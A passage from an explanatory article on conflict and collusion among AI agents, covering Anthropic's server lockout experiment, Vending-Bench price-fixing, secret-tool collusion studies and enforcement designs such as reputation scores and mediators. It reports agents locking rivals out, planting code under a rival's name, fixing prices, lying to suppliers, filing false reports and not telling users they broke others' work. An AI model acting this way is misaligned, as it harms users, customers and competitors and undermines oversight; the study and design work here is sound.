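| Ending | What Anthropic counted |
|---|---|
| Force | one agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | all but one agent refused to go on |
| Truce | all the agents agreed on a way to end it, by standing down or otherwise |
| Not settled | none of these happened |

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, about 118 of 120. Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and each left dozens unresolved. When Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled, they mostly did so within two hours.

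The 98% figure covers only how the episodes ended. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, reversed the lockout, and only then made peace. Anthropic reports that the Mythos models often locked their rivals out before resolving things productively, and concludes that being more capable doesn't make a model better at getting along with others. An agent that has locked out its rivals might offer fair terms or dictate them, and both would count as a truce. On a live server, the fight would also have affected customers before the agents made peace.

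The agents that made peace did so by finding out what the others wanted. They came to see their rivals as agents with conflicting instructions rather than as attackers. Many left notes for each other in text files or in the descriptions that accompany code changes. They apologised, removed their malicious code, explained the clash and asked for a human to step in. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon" (a daemon is a program that runs in the background).

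Anthropic blames the older models' escalation on their repeated failure to consider what the others were trying to do. Another of its tests, in which the agents had no reason to fight, supports this. Groups of up to 80 copies spent 12 hours building a computer game together. In the largest groups, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 code changes and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few made it into the shared version, and changes often conflicted with one another. So at least part of the older models' poor record on the server probably reflects difficulty in dealing with peers of any kind.

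Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes to the game, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. But agents can't avoid each other this way when the server has room for only one back end.

Anthropic also points to a problem with autonomy. People want agents that get past obstacles without help, but an agent that is good at this may treat a rival as another obstacle. The same agent has to recognise when the instructions are the problem, and then stop and ask.

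### Settling the matter by tournament

In several episodes, copies of Mythos 5 proposed and ran a tournament to compare how well the application performed in each language. The agents whose languages lost gave up their claim to the codebase.

In its recorded reasoning, the Rust agent wrote that it wanted all parties to agree on an "objective, verifiable criterion" and noted that Rust would probably win such a contest. It described the proposal as self-serving but principled, and as its best honest route to getting its version installed. It also reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping", meaning picking the measure that suits oneself.

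A hypothetical calculation shows why the other agents' consent to a speed contest is surprising. Suppose each agent values only having its own language on the server, and that this is worth 1. Three identical copies that fight to the end should each win about a third of the time. If Rust wins 80% of speed contests and the other two languages win 10% each, the Go agent should refuse the contest unless it expects to lose more than 0.23 by fighting on. Perhaps the other agents didn't notice that the contest favored Rust, or perhaps they expected to lose more than that in a fight. They may also have cared about having a working server, regardless of which language they were told to install.

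The losing Go and TypeScript agents also kept their word and conceded gracefully, though nothing in Anthropic's account forced them to accept the result. Clifton had worried about this lack of enforcement in coin tosses. Their compliance is encouraging, but all three agents were copies of one model, so each could reasonably expect the others to honour a deal that it would honour itself. An agent would not have that assurance with a rival from another company.

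### Is a truce good for the users?

If the three instructions came from one owner who had overlooked the contradiction, the best outcome is for the agents to stop, clean up and ask which language the owner wants, as they did in some of the truces. A tournament to find the fastest language is less useful to this owner, who didn't ask for the fastest and may want Go because the company's engineers know it.

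If the instructions came from three different clients, the tournament leaves two of them without what they asked for, by a standard none of them chose. Their agents agreed to this in a negotiation the clients knew nothing about, and a client would be furious with a lawyer who settled a case that way. The clients find out only if their agents tell them, and agents in ClashBench often failed to report that they had broken someone else's work.

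A tournament is still better than a war for most of the clients, and for the clients as a group. Two of the three lose either way, and a war may leave all three paying for the damage. But a client is worse off with a tournament if its agent would have won the war, or if its agent agrees to a rigged contest.

Truces in which the agents hand the decision back to people avoid most of these objections. Anthropic counts them together with the tournaments, so it is unclear from the 98% how many users would have kept a say in the outcome. Anthropic acknowledges that autonomy brings benefits but reduces human oversight and corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to accept correction.

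### How far the results generalise

The biggest limitation of the server experiment is that its agents were identical models. Copies of one model tend to do the same thing in the same situation. When Anthropic started 30 copies at once to build the game, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. This similarity might make truces easier, since each agent can guess how the others think, but it can also work against cooperation. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where the agents could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which badly hurt their scores. The server experiment is therefore weak evidence of what a Claude agent and a GPT agent would do to each other.

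The experiment also covered only one kind of task, migrating one back end, and the agents had enough privileges to lock each other out. An agent without those privileges can't win by force and may give up or ask for help much sooner. Anthropic describes no version in which the agents knew about each other from the start or could talk to each other, so it is hard to tell which change would have prevented the fights. The set-up is at least based on behaviour in real use.

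Newer models may also behave better partly because they recognise tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which models had to tell real work from synthetic copies of the same tasks. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview were right 79% of the time, compared with 68% for the older Opus 4.7. A peaceful ending is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the agents suspect that someone is grading them. However, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 had more trouble spotting tests that used a working Claude Code environment, as the server experiment did. The Mythos Preview copy that worried about harming "real colleagues" also seems to have taken the situation seriously.

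Finally, Anthropic was studying its own models and had an obvious interest in the finding that its newest ones did best. However, it also published many findings that reflect badly on all of them, including the lockouts by its most capable models.

Outside commentators mostly weren't surprised by the fights. In TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, called conflict a foreseeable outcome of giving autonomous systems competing objectives and the means to act on them. Kevin Surace, chief executive of the security company Token, pointed to the agents' goals, credentials and tools, and said the lesson wasn't that AI had suddenly become evil. Both men sell security products, so they can profit from alarm, but their explanation fits the evidence.

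Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher at Black Hills Information Security, added that two agents could cause a security incident because neither understands the other's intent or authority. The episodes began with that kind of misunderstanding. He also worried about speed, since agents can make thousands of decisions before a security team notices anything unusual. Anderson expects that as training rewards agents more aggressively for finishing tasks, subtler mistakes in their instructions could set off surprising conflicts, even among agents meant to cooperate.

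### Rivals that cooperate against someone else

The competing agents in Anthropic's pricing game, the simulated market whose sellers agreed on minimum prices, made peace almost at once. The game is a version of Bertrand competition, in which sellers of the same product set their prices and buyers go to the cheapest. Each agent bought the product for 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. In theory, sellers undercut each other until the price is close to 10 and almost no profit is left. But in the first round, one agent wrote to the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate over who would serve which customers.

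Repeated play can make such a cartel stable. Suppose n sellers share a total profit of Π in every round, a seller that undercuts the others takes nearly all of Π once, and everyone earns nothing afterwards because of the price war. With a discount factor of δ, keeping the agreement is at least as good if

Π/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ Π, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is 2/3 with three sellers and 7/8 with eight, so large cartels should be harder to hold together. The calculation also assumes that everyone can see a price cut. Anthropic's agents could see price cuts in the public listings, which also let them match prices without a private channel.

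Several things probably explain why these agents cooperated so quickly while those on the server fought. The sellers could divide the profit, whereas the server couldn't run three back ends at once. The sellers also knew from the start that they had competitors, and could use the private channel to ask what the others wanted. The cost of their agreement fell on the buyers, who had no access to the channel.

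#### Accepting a secret advantage

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether an agent will join a secret alliance when offered the means. Four agents play a game, and one of them is offered a secret tool and clearly told that the tool is unfair to the other players. If it accepts, it picks a partner, and the tool starts working only if the partner also agrees. The tool is either a private message channel or a shared strategic hint. Either agent can refuse without penalty.

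The researchers used two games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and claim that they match a target card, and only the next player may challenge the claim. Each failed challenge raises the loser's risk of elimination. The hint tells allies to let each other's bluffs pass and to challenge everyone else. A challenge is the only check on a bluff, so the other players lose that check when the next player is the bluffer's ally. In Cleanup, players pick apples that grow back only while someone keeps a river clean, and a player can freeze a neighbour for five steps. Allies can share the apples and freeze only outsiders.

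Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, often while acknowledging in their explanations that the tools were unfair. Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every such offer. Both were much more willing when neutral wording left out the unfairness:

| Model | Accepted the channel, neutral wording | Accepted the hint, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58% | 90% |
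| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 49% |

Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that a model that refuses an offer described as unfair won't necessarily refuse the capability itself. That is right, though accepting a tool nobody has called unfair is less serious than accepting one after a warning. The change of wording shows that these models respond to the label, and the results suggest that they often don't work out the unfairness for themselves.

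Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals are also hard to interpret as a principled stand, because it refused even tools that were openly available to every player on equal terms. Qwen2.5-72B accepted these fair tools every time, so it did distinguish between the two kinds of offer.

Instructions to win explain only part of the behaviour. When the researchers removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, all eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) accepted as often as before. GPT-4.1 accepted the hint 14% of the time, down from 100%, but it still took the private channel every time.

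Many of the proposed alliances never formed because GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 usually invited Claude Sonnet 4.5, which always refused. They chose it as their partner in 97% and 95%, respectively, of the hint offers they accepted. Only 3% of GPT-4.1's hint offers led to a working alliance. One agent that reliably refuses can therefore block much of the collusion, as long as the others keep asking it.

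When alliances did form, the allies coordinated against the others, opened lasting gaps in score and made rewards less equal. The researchers measured this only in four small open-weight models (7 to 8 billion parameters), over three random seeds. All four were well behind the best systems by 2026, so the evidence that current models would accept such an offer is stronger than the evidence about how much harm they would do after accepting it.

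### Vending-Bench Arena

The longest-running contest between models comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses. In the basic version, Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and manages a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices, and its score is its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. According to TechFeed, they can email each other, trade and send money, and they know that their competitors are AIs, but human pseudonyms hide which model runs which machine.

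According to *Andon Labs*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview, the Arena's instructions threaten underperforming agents with shutdown. The models in the Hunger Game debates became more competitive under a similar threat, so some of the agents' behavior in the Arena may be a response to the shutdown threat.

Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel when it first competed on Vending-Bench. Later Claude models went further. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists behavior the company had seen from Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview: fixing prices, lying about paying refunds, and using control over a competitor's supplies to dictate its prices.

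#### What changed when Anthropic removed some of the training

Opus 4.7 had received both the business training and the training against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that these had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left them out of Opus 4.8. In Vending-Bench 2, the new model didn't show the same misbehaviour, but it also earned much less:

| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7's final balance | Opus 4.8's final balance |
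|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 was easier to cheat than Opus 4.7, sending about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers. In one run, Opus 4.8 paid more than $9,000 for a worthless "membership". Opus 4.7 also talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. In the Arena, Opus 4.8 lost to both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

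The training doesn't account for the whole drop in earnings. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens (units of text) as Opus 4.7. This filled its memory sooner, so it condensed its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the model forgot things as a result, which would explain why it did so much better at the lower effort setting. The two models surely differ in other ways, and neither company published a test that changed only that training.

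Still, the pattern makes sense, because an agent that has learned to expect lies and hard bargaining has also learned what they can achieve. Removing those lessons made Opus 4.8 more honest and easier to fool. Anthropic says it is working on training that would improve a model's business skills while keeping it ethical.

Andon Labs found no deception or power-seeking in Opus 4.8, but the model still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. Anderson's claim that the bad behaviour disappeared therefore overstates the change. In one run the model considered whether a deal was collusion that others might report, decided that the simulation's rules allowed it, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. Cartels depend on the threat of retaliation, and the model often threatened competitors with a price war if they left, telling one that its reserves would run out first.

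When Opus 4.8 turned down a shady deal, it seemed to do so to avoid the consequences. It once skipped an agreement as "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons for refusing. Opus 4.8 also often realised that it was in a simulation, and sometimes wondered what punishments the simulation might contain. An agent that behaves well because it expects a penalty may behave differently where it expects none, so Opus 4.8's better record may not carry over to real markets.

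The improvement didn't last into the next generation. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer so it could dictate the competitor's prices, and it told a supplier about a cheaper rival quote that didn't exist. Against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena, it was the only model to start a price-fixing scheme. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8.

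#### A cartel between different models

The Arena can also show how deals between different models turn out. In a July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol competed against Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with all three buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), citing a TechCrunch article, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to sell for no less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14.

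Undercutting by a penny was profitable because customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option. If all three sellers charge $2.15, each sells to about 33 of every 100 customers and makes about $22 in profit. If one charges $2.14 and gets all 100, it makes $64 until the others react. TechFeed reported that GPT-5.6 Sol finished the year first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. One round can't show that the betrayal decided the order, and GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Opus 5 was small.

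The agents in Anthropic's pricing game soon settled on price floors, while this agreement between three different models failed as soon as the others had accepted it. The two games differ in too many ways to attribute the different outcomes to the models alone, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that the truces among copies of Mythos 5 would hold with somebody else's agent.

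## Rules and system designs that protect rivals from one another

Agents that fight over a server may or may not make peace, but the server's owner doesn't have to wait and see. Whoever runs a shared system sets the conditions under which rivals meet there. In the routing example, A gains 2 by cutting off B's feed, minus c for effort, risk and retaliation, and an operator can change that sum in four places:

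| What the operator changes | In the routing example | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| A's ability | A can't reach B's feed | narrow permissions, separate workspaces, ownership records, logs that agents can't alter |
| A's gain | B has another source, so A gains less than 2 | backup and shared sources |
| A's cost | A expects to lose more than 2 | identification, detection, penalties |
| The conflict | A no longer needs B to go wrong | notice, schedulers, mediators, a human who decides, one agent for everybody |

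Each remedy costs something, and a rival can turn most of them into weapons.

### Taking away the means

Permissions are more dependable than instructions, which changed behaviour only a little in ClashBench, because an agent without permission to stop a rival's process can't stop it. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, distinguishes an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how much it decides for itself). Narrow permissions shrink the action-space, so they work even when the agent's judgement is poor.

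In a case that became public in August 2026, an AI assistant booking gym classes for its user in Australia removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). A booking system that let each customer's software change only that customer's own entries would have prevented the removal.

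Narrow permissions can also stop agents from doing something useful. Paliskara and colleagues simulated a shared computing budget in which every agent could kill or shrink any job. GPT and Qwen agents did this to other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, Claude Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Yet runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, presumably because the agents were killing or shrinking less important jobs. If no agent can stop another's job, whichever agent fills the budget first has the advantage, and a selfish agent would soon learn to start early.

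Separate workspaces protect files and notes, but they require duplicate machines and later merging. They don't protect anything the agents have to share. In Anthropic's server experiment, three agents each had their own virtual machine, but they fought over a fourth, shared machine.

Records of who owns a task help only if rivals can't erase them. Agents in ClashBench often broke tasks that held an explicit lock. A lock file that any agent can delete works only if every agent chooses to respect it, so the operating system or another program outside the agents' reach has to hold the record. An agent can still abuse the record by claiming things it doesn't need. Claims that expire limit this, though an owner may lose its claim partway through a long job.

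Logs that agents can add to but not alter make retaliation and penalties work better, because a victim can find out what happened. The system itself has to record who did what, or an agent can write its sabotage into the log under a rival's name.

Saboteurs can use an accurate public record to make their lies more effective. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated a market of 18 agents, all running DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could make only one of three goods and benefited only from the other two, so it had to trade, but a trading partner could take its goods and deliver nothing. Saboteurs who joined later did little harm with generic lies because the honest agents trusted the public record of trades. The saboteurs did better when they cited a real trade and added a claim that nobody could check, such as that a partner was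 saving its best offers for someone else. Combined with many tempting fake offers, this tactic cut trade between honest agents by 28.5% over 50 rounds.

### Making the loss matter less

The operator can also leave the feed within A's reach and make sure that B has another source of information. In the routing example, adding a second feed halved the amount A could put toward each cut, and when A and B shared a feed, A lost its own information by breaking it.

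A clinic simulation by Paliskara and colleagues offers some evidence that a backup source of information helps agents, although it involved no attacks. Urgent patients phoned a fully booked clinic, and each of 17 to 52 agents acted for one caller. The agents could message each other and read shared patient notes and the calendar. Without messages, four of the five models did at least as well, and Opus 5 went from handling 69.5% of patients successfully to 81.0%. In the computing-budget setting, which had no shared notes, removing messages cut Opus 5's score from 30% of the best possible result to 7%. The settings differ in other ways too, but the second source of information probably explains some of the gap.

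Someone has to pay for a backup source, and it has to fail independently of the main one. A rival could supply the backup, perhaps at a low price, and then corrupt both sources. Shared notes carry a similar risk, because an agent that can write to them can mislead everyone who reads them at once.

An owner can change its agent's instructions for free to reduce the agent's incentive to attack rivals. In the routing example, A gained less from the attack when told to maximise deliveries than when told to maximise its lead. Rival owners have no obligation to make the same change.

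### Making an attack expensive

If an attack leads to a penalty P with probability m, A holds back when mP is more than 2. If the operator catches half of all attacks, a penalty just above 4 is enough. If it catches only one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 20, which is more than three mornings' earnings.

Penalties also depend on identifying the agent responsible. Some of the agents in the server experiment planted code that looked like another agent's work, so an operator that trusted this evidence would have punished the victim. Credentials that agents can't forge would help, but not if agents use each other's accounts, as copies of Mythos 5 did in British tests. Reliable identification also makes it easier for a saboteur to find its strongest competitor.

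Ng and Shen compared several kinds of enforcement with a market in which agents could only talk. Four saboteurs joined after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150. The table gives the average benefit to an honest agent:

| What agents had besides conversation | Rounds 1–50, no saboteurs | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral program that can carry out trades | 359 | 1,556 |
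| Freedom to drop trading partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| A regulator with automatic fines and suspensions | 318 | 1,288 |
| Nothing | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Formal complaints, with a filing fee | 206 | 852 |
| Paying 1 to take 3 from another agent | 189 | 685 |

The two systems in which agents themselves punished others did worst. Ng and Shen attribute this to agents leaving the punishing to others and to fees deterring complaints. These can't be the only causes. If agents had ignored the option to punish, the market should have done about as well as the one with no system in place, but it was far behind even before any saboteur arrived. Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so it is hard to say more.

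### When enforcement becomes a weapon

A rule that punishes misconduct gives every agent a new way to hurt its rivals. Suppose the road authority bans any delivery system that someone reports for tampering. If A falsely reported B, it would have the roads to itself and earn 10 every morning instead of 6. That gain of 4 is twice what A gets by cutting off B's feed.

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, found that language models do this. They built three competitive environments, each with rules adapted from real ones:

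- In social media marketing, each agent wrote posts for a product and earned one point per vote from simulated users. The rules came from Meta's advertising standards.
- In the chatbot market, two agents at a time answered the same request, and the one that users preferred earned a point. OpenAI's usage policies supplied the rules.
- In the fishery, agents harvested a shared lake that recovered only if they left enough fish. Here the rules came from a United Nations code of conduct.

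Half the agents in each run were good and half were bad. The researchers made one set of bad agents by training a model further on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments, but still told these agents to follow the rules. They made three other sets with instructions alone, ranging from "win at all costs" to an explicit order to misuse the reporting system. Any agent could report another, and under the simplest rule every report removed its target for the rest of the 15 rounds.

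The retrained bad agents broke the rules more often than the good ones. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the bad agents also filed many false reports, and good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. Some bad agents, but no good ones, reasoned explicitly about eliminating competitors. The same thing happened with a second model, GPT-OSS-120B.

In the fishery, the retrained agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest. An advertiser benefits from removing any competitor, even one that follows the rules, but a fishing agent is better off removing the ones that overfish. Agents told to win at all costs reported so indiscriminately that the fishery lost most of its agents within three rounds.

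#### Checking reports and scoring reporters

A system can guard against false accusations by checking each report before acting on it. Ye and Steinhardt had a very small language model look at the accused agent's recent actions and remove the agent only if the violation was clear. Under this rule, a false accuser can try again next round without penalty. They also tested a stricter rule that removes the accuser if the check doesn't confirm the report, but this also removes honest agents that make a mistake.

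Their other approach is to keep a reliability score for every reporter. If v of an agent's reports have proved valid and f have proved false, its score is

score = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

A new agent therefore starts at 2/3. The mechanism works as follows:

1. When an agent reports someone, the reporter's score is added to the accused agent's suspicion total.
2. When the total reaches 2/3, the small model checks the accused and removes it if the violation is clear.
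3. Everyone who contributed a report gets a valid or a false report on its record, and the total goes back to zero.

A new agent's report is enough to trigger a check by itself. After one false report, the agent's score is 2/4, so its reports need support from another source. The weakness is that an agent can regain its credibility with true reports. Two true reports make up for each false one, so a dishonest agent can keep its score at 2/3 or above while a third of its reports are false.

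The escalating version makes each lie more expensive than the last. The first false report counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9:

score = (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3(1 + 2 + … + f))

| False reports | Simple score, no valid reports | Valid reports needed to get back to 2/3 | Escalating score, no valid reports | Valid reports needed to get back to 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
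| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.10 | 36 |

An agent can tell up to 33 lies in 100 reports and stay at 2/3 under the simple score, but only 5 under the escalating one.

#### Which mechanism worked where

At the same share of rule-breakers removed, the best mechanism removed half as many compliant agents as the rule that acts on every report. Ye and Steinhardt also give each mechanism a single number for how well it separated the two groups, where 1 means no better than removing agents at random and higher is better:

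| Environment and bad agents | Remove anyone reported | Check first | Check, and remove false accusers | Simple score | Escalating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, retrained | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, hinted at abuse | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing, told to abuse | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
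| Chatbots, retrained | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbots, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, hinted at abuse | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to abuse | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, retrained | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery, hinted at abuse | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
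| Fishery, told to abuse | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Acting on every report did worse than chance in five of the twelve settings. Removing false accusers did best where the bad agents lied constantly, because each lie gave another opportunity to catch them, but it did worse than chance with the retrained chatbots. Checking reports before acting on them did best in both settings where marketing or chatbot agents were only told to win, but failed in the fishery when agents were ordered to abuse the system.

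The escalating score came first or second in eleven settings, so it is the sensible choice for an operator that doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect. In eight settings it also needed less checking than verifying every report, though in one it needed 71% more. Its weakness is that agents that lie are ignored but never removed. Against chatbots with orders to abuse the system, it scored 1.83, compared with 6.83 for removing false accusers.

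I wouldn't put much weight on small differences in this table, and operators shouldn't either. When Ye and Steinhardt varied the size of the penalty, with four runs per setting, the scores fluctuated. For chatbots told to win, they went from 4.43 to 3.13 to 6.61 to 3.64 as the penalty grew.

The formula also allows agents to collude. Seven agents with three lies each still add up to 2/3, which is enough to force a check, and they gain if the small model makes a mistake. An adversary might also attack that model directly, which the experiments didn't test. An agent that can return under a new name starts again at 2/3, so the scheme depends on identifying agents reliably.

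Anderson raises a related problem for companies that train agents together. If harmful behaviour earns high reward, adding another language model to grade it pressures the agents to hide the behaviour better or to collude against the grader.

### Removing the conflict

Some conflicts persist only because the agents don't know enough about each other. Telling them that others are present takes almost no effort, but the ClashBench instructions suggest that it helps little when one agent still has to give way.

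Instructions helped more in the simulated clinic, where the agents' main problem was timidity. They offered urgent patients a later day or a waiting list because they didn't want to move a routine appointment. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on facts they heard from relatives, and book before ending the call. The success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. House rules against overriding other people's choices in a group order helped much less, and agents still overrode those choices.

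A scheduler tells each agent when or where to act. Even a crude one can help. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity (2026)* describes groups of nine agents that all saw the same record and had to spread themselves over the available capacity. One model's groups finished 6.00 jobs on average when the agents had no numbers, 7.25 when each agent got a different number, and 5.12 when all nine got the same one. Different numbers gave the agents a way to make different choices, but they didn't help another model, Haiku, whose agents all made the same choice regardless. An agent that learns how the numbers work has a reason to claim a better one, so the scheduler has to assign the numbers itself.

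#### Mediators

A mediator is a neutral party that agents can let decide for them. Suppose each of the two delivery systems can let a program with a published rule decide whether to attack the other's feed. If both use the program, it leaves both feeds alone. If only one does, the program acts for that system and cuts off the other's feed.

If B hands over its decision to the mediator, A gets 6 by doing the same but only 4 by staying out and attacking, because the mediator attacks back at once. If B stays out and attacks, A gets 4 by handing over, which is as good as anything else it could do. Handing over is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and the two systems can keep the peace even if they meet only once. They can do this without trusting each other, as long as they trust the mediator.

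Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested this idea on six language models in four games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models proposed mediators, voted on them, and then chose whether to use the winner. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates, the results were:

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Partners change, but each sees the other's past behaviour | 0.32 |
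| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.70 |
| Contracts that move payoffs between players | 0.80 |

In simulations where users switched to whichever models earned more, mediators and contracts both produced nearly full cooperation. Weaker models were the main obstacle, since GPT-4o and a small Qwen model often didn't delegate even when it was in their interest.

The neutral program in Ng and Shen's market was also a mediator, and it was the only arrangement under which honest agents did better as more saboteurs arrived. Contracts, the best arrangement in *CoopEval*, did worse there than conversation alone. Agents breached 21.3% of the contracts that came due and seemed discouraged by the administrative work. The strongest attack on the mediator left honest agents 13.3% worse off. That figure is uncertain because the first version of the attack left them 14% better off,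 and each version ran only once.

A mediator can also act earlier, when firms choose which agents to send. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, treat that choice as a game and describe four ways a mediator might intervene.

A platform can raise rivals' total earnings by restricting their options. For example, two firms send agents to bargain over a contract. Each can use an expensive or a cheap model, and firm 2 can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. Both choose cheap models, firm 2 adds the tool, and each earns 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, firm 1 earns 4.62 and firm 2 earns 3.85, so the total rises from 7.80 to 8.47.

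The rule took an information source away from Firm 2 and left it slightly worse off, while Firm 1 gained 0.72. A firm that can't cut off a competitor's data feed itself might find it easier to persuade the platform to ban the feed.

A mediator can sometimes get rivals to coordinate by promising a payment it never has to make. Suppose two firms need to use the same message format, but each prefers a different one. If both use firm 1's format, firm 1 earns 5 and firm 2 earns 3. If both use firm 2's, those earnings are reversed, and if their formats differ, each loses 2. The mediator promises firm 1 a bonus of 6 if it uses its own format and firm 2 doesn't. Firm 1 now does best with its own format whatever firm 2 does, so firm 2 adopts it too and the mediator pays nothing. Firm 2 would have preferred the opposite promise, so both firms have a reason to lobby the mediator.

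**Recommendations.** The mediator could instead toss a coin and tell both firms which format to use. Neither firm gains by disobeying alone, and each earns 4 on average. This is the cheapest of the four if both firms trust the coin.

A platform that knows what users want can decide how much to tell each firm. It might give firms slightly different advice to keep their products varied. This gives the platform the same power over a firm's information that a hostile rival would want.

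Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that bans work only where a platform controls the tools, and that payments work only where it already charges for something. Open networks of agents often have no such platform. Madmon and Tennenholtz also concede that mediation can do more harm than good in a market that would have corrected itself.

Tewolde and colleagues warn that helping AI systems cooperate also helps them collude. In the Vending-Bench Arena, a mediator that set all three sellers' prices would have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from undercutting the cartel, and customers would have kept paying the agreed price.

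#### One agent for everybody

The most thorough remedy is to give all the users one agent. Paliskara and colleagues compared this arrangement, which they call a coordinator, with teams in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. Their 77 scenarios covered four settings: the computing budget, the clinic, a queue of code changes competing to make a release deadline, and group food orders and bookings.

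| Share of the best possible result | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, one per user | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, one per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Release queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders, one user made a specific request, such as having only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

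Open conflict explains only part of the gap. As the budget teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases the message hadn't reached its working context when it checked out. These agents missed information because of bad timing, not because a rival withheld it. A small change to the platform, blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages, rescued 73.1% of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 45.5% for retrying alone.

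Users can keep their own agents and still get many of the benefits of a coordinator. Adding a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, improved the budget teams' results at every size. Leads told to rank jobs by value beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight, but not sixteen. In the release queue, Opus 5 agents that knew the order of priority but had no lead did about as well as a team with one.

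These tests make the coordinator look better than it would in practice. The researchers derived the value of each job from the urgency its user expressed, so nobody gained by exaggerating. Real users would, and a coordinator that believes them will favour whoever exaggerates most. The coordinator also sees everyone's private requests. Colleagues may accept that, but competing firms probably won't, because of the same conflict of interest that keeps them from sharing a lawyer.

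#### A person who decides

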